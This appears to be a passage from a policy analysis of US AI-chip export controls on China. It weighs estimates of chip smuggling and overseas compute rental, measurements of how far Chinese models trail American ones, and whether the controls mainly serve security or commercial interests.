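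*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, gives a smaller estimate. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. The estimate covers only Malaysia and stops before the sharp price rise of 2026, so it doesn't contradict the SemiAnalysis estimate.

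Seizures are tiny by comparison. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers falsely declared as electrical components. At $400,000 each, the shipment would have contained about 30 servers. The Asia Society cites a larger American case, a $2.5 billion indictment involving the server maker Supermicro, and says that relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse was enough to defeat the checks.

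The table compares the main routes. The second and third rows may be part of the first, and the chips differ in power.

| Route | Published estimate | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion to China, all years (Nanos and colleagues) | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 750,000 |
| Imports through other countries, 2026 (Nanos and colleagues) | At least $11 billion | 220,000 |
| Diversion through Malaysia, 2024 and 2025 (Juniewicz) | $3 billion | 60,000 |
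| Rental abroad, end of 2026 (Institute for Progress) | Compute of 1 million H100s | 1 million |
| Legal purchases of Nvidia's weaker chips, to the end of 2025 (CSIS) | 2.69 million chips | 2.69 million |

Chinese companies have obtained more American compute by legally renting and buying it than public evidence shows them getting from smugglers. The Institute for Progress had expected the rented compute to grow to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

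The November rule has already disrupted that growth. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad.

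### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Its figures combine many tests into one index and run to December 2025. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

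The lag may have been shorter for other Chinese labs. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, so this gap is useful but indirect evidence of the lag between the two countries.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller:

- 2.7% in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, according to Caixin Global (2026);
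- 6% in June 2026, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026);
- about 3% in October, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

A small percentage gap between two models' scores can correspond to a long delay. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, 6% below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's o3 had passed 144.6 in April, seven and a half months earlier. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 100 points from every score would increase the gap between V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to 17%.

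A lag measured in months is easier to interpret but also depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that labs release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. An analyst has to compare it with the American model scoring just above or below it, or fit a smooth line through all of them, and each choice gives a different lag.

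The gap also varies greatly by task. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work by AI agents, with 1543 points to Fable's 1574 (Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026)). The scale works like chess ratings, so a 31-point lead means Fable would win about 54% of comparisons between the two. But K3 cost more to run than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, a serious drawback for a lab short of chips.

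K3 did far worse at hacking, scoring 32.2% in tests by British and American government institutes, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). One of the tests measures whether a model can write a working attack when given a known software flaw (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

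Four to eight months seems the most reasonable estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones in general ability in 2026. Comparisons of publicly released models can understate the American lead because they miss any stronger model that a lab withholds from public release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### China without the controls

Nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done without the controls. Even comparing before and after is difficult, because the controls began in October 2022 and Epoch AI's measurements of the gap start in 2023.

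If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Dario Amodei guesses, and Chinese labs would have had *k* times as much compute without the controls, then the controls have delayed them by 12 × log *k* ÷ log 4 months.

| Chinese compute without controls, as a multiple of today's | Months lost to the controls | Gap without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 months |
| 1.33 | 2.5 | 5.5 months |
| 2 | 6 | 2 months |
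| 2.8 | 8.9 | China about 1 month ahead |

Every row is consistent with the measured gap of eight months, so we can't tell from the gap alone whether the controls did nothing or kept China from taking the lead. Critics who call the controls a failure because the gap is small are assuming the first row, usually without saying so.

The last row is a rough upper limit. Before the controls, China provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue. If it were buying 26% of Nvidia's output in 2026, it would gain the equivalent of 6 million H100s, on top of the 3.3 million it can use now. This estimate is probably too high, because Beijing might have limited the purchases to protect Huawei, and Chinese companies would have rented and smuggled fewer chips if they could have bought them openly.

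Copying makes the effect of the controls harder to see. A lab that trains on Claude's answers or adopts published methods can stay close to the frontier with much less compute. A model's score also depends on many things besides chips. Zhipu was so short of chips in the winter that it had to turn away customers, yet by June its GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents.

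Some of China's compute shortage is, for now, its own government's choice, so the shortage alone doesn't prove that American controls are responsible. Beijing has held up about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. They have as much processing power as the same number of H100s, so admitting them would increase the compute available to Chinese companies by about 18%.

Tencent's statement is still good evidence that the controls slow at least some training, and the rush to rent chips abroad suggests that Chinese companies couldn't get enough at home. The American Action Forum compares the controls to the ones the US and its allies imposed on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, which delayed the bloc's technology without stopping it. The delay so far seems most likely to be months rather than years, but it could grow if training comes to need far more chips and Chinese companies can no longer get around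 the controls.

The November rule may allow a better test, because it affects some companies much more than others. If Moonshot and MiniMax, which own few chips, release models more slowly in 2027 while Alibaba and Tencent stay closer to their earlier pace, the difference would be decent evidence that lost compute caused the delay. It wouldn't be conclusive, since start-ups can also fall behind for lack of money.

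### One delay, two benefits

If Tencent's next model is late, the Chinese military will get its capabilities later, and American labs will face a weaker competitor in the meantime. The Asia Society supports the controls partly for this commercial benefit, arguing that chip sales would help Chinese developers compete with US companies in world markets.

A lab would want the controls to slow Chinese developers whether it cared only about profit or only about security. Better evidence on how well the controls work would therefore help show whether Anthropic is right about the policy, but not why Anthropic supports it.

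The controls may not benefit American companies and American security equally. When Zhipu limits sign-ups for its coding service, some customers may go to an American competitor, but the Chinese military loses little, because it can run many of its own systems on a few thousand chips. Kimi K3's results suggest that the security benefit is larger, because K3 was furthest behind at hacking, which matters most for security, and nearly level at the office work that companies pay for.

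If the controls caused that pattern, they have so far helped American security more than American labs' sales. The pattern would still be weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because export controls can't target one ability. They limit how many chips Moonshot can use, but Moonshot decides what to train its models to do.
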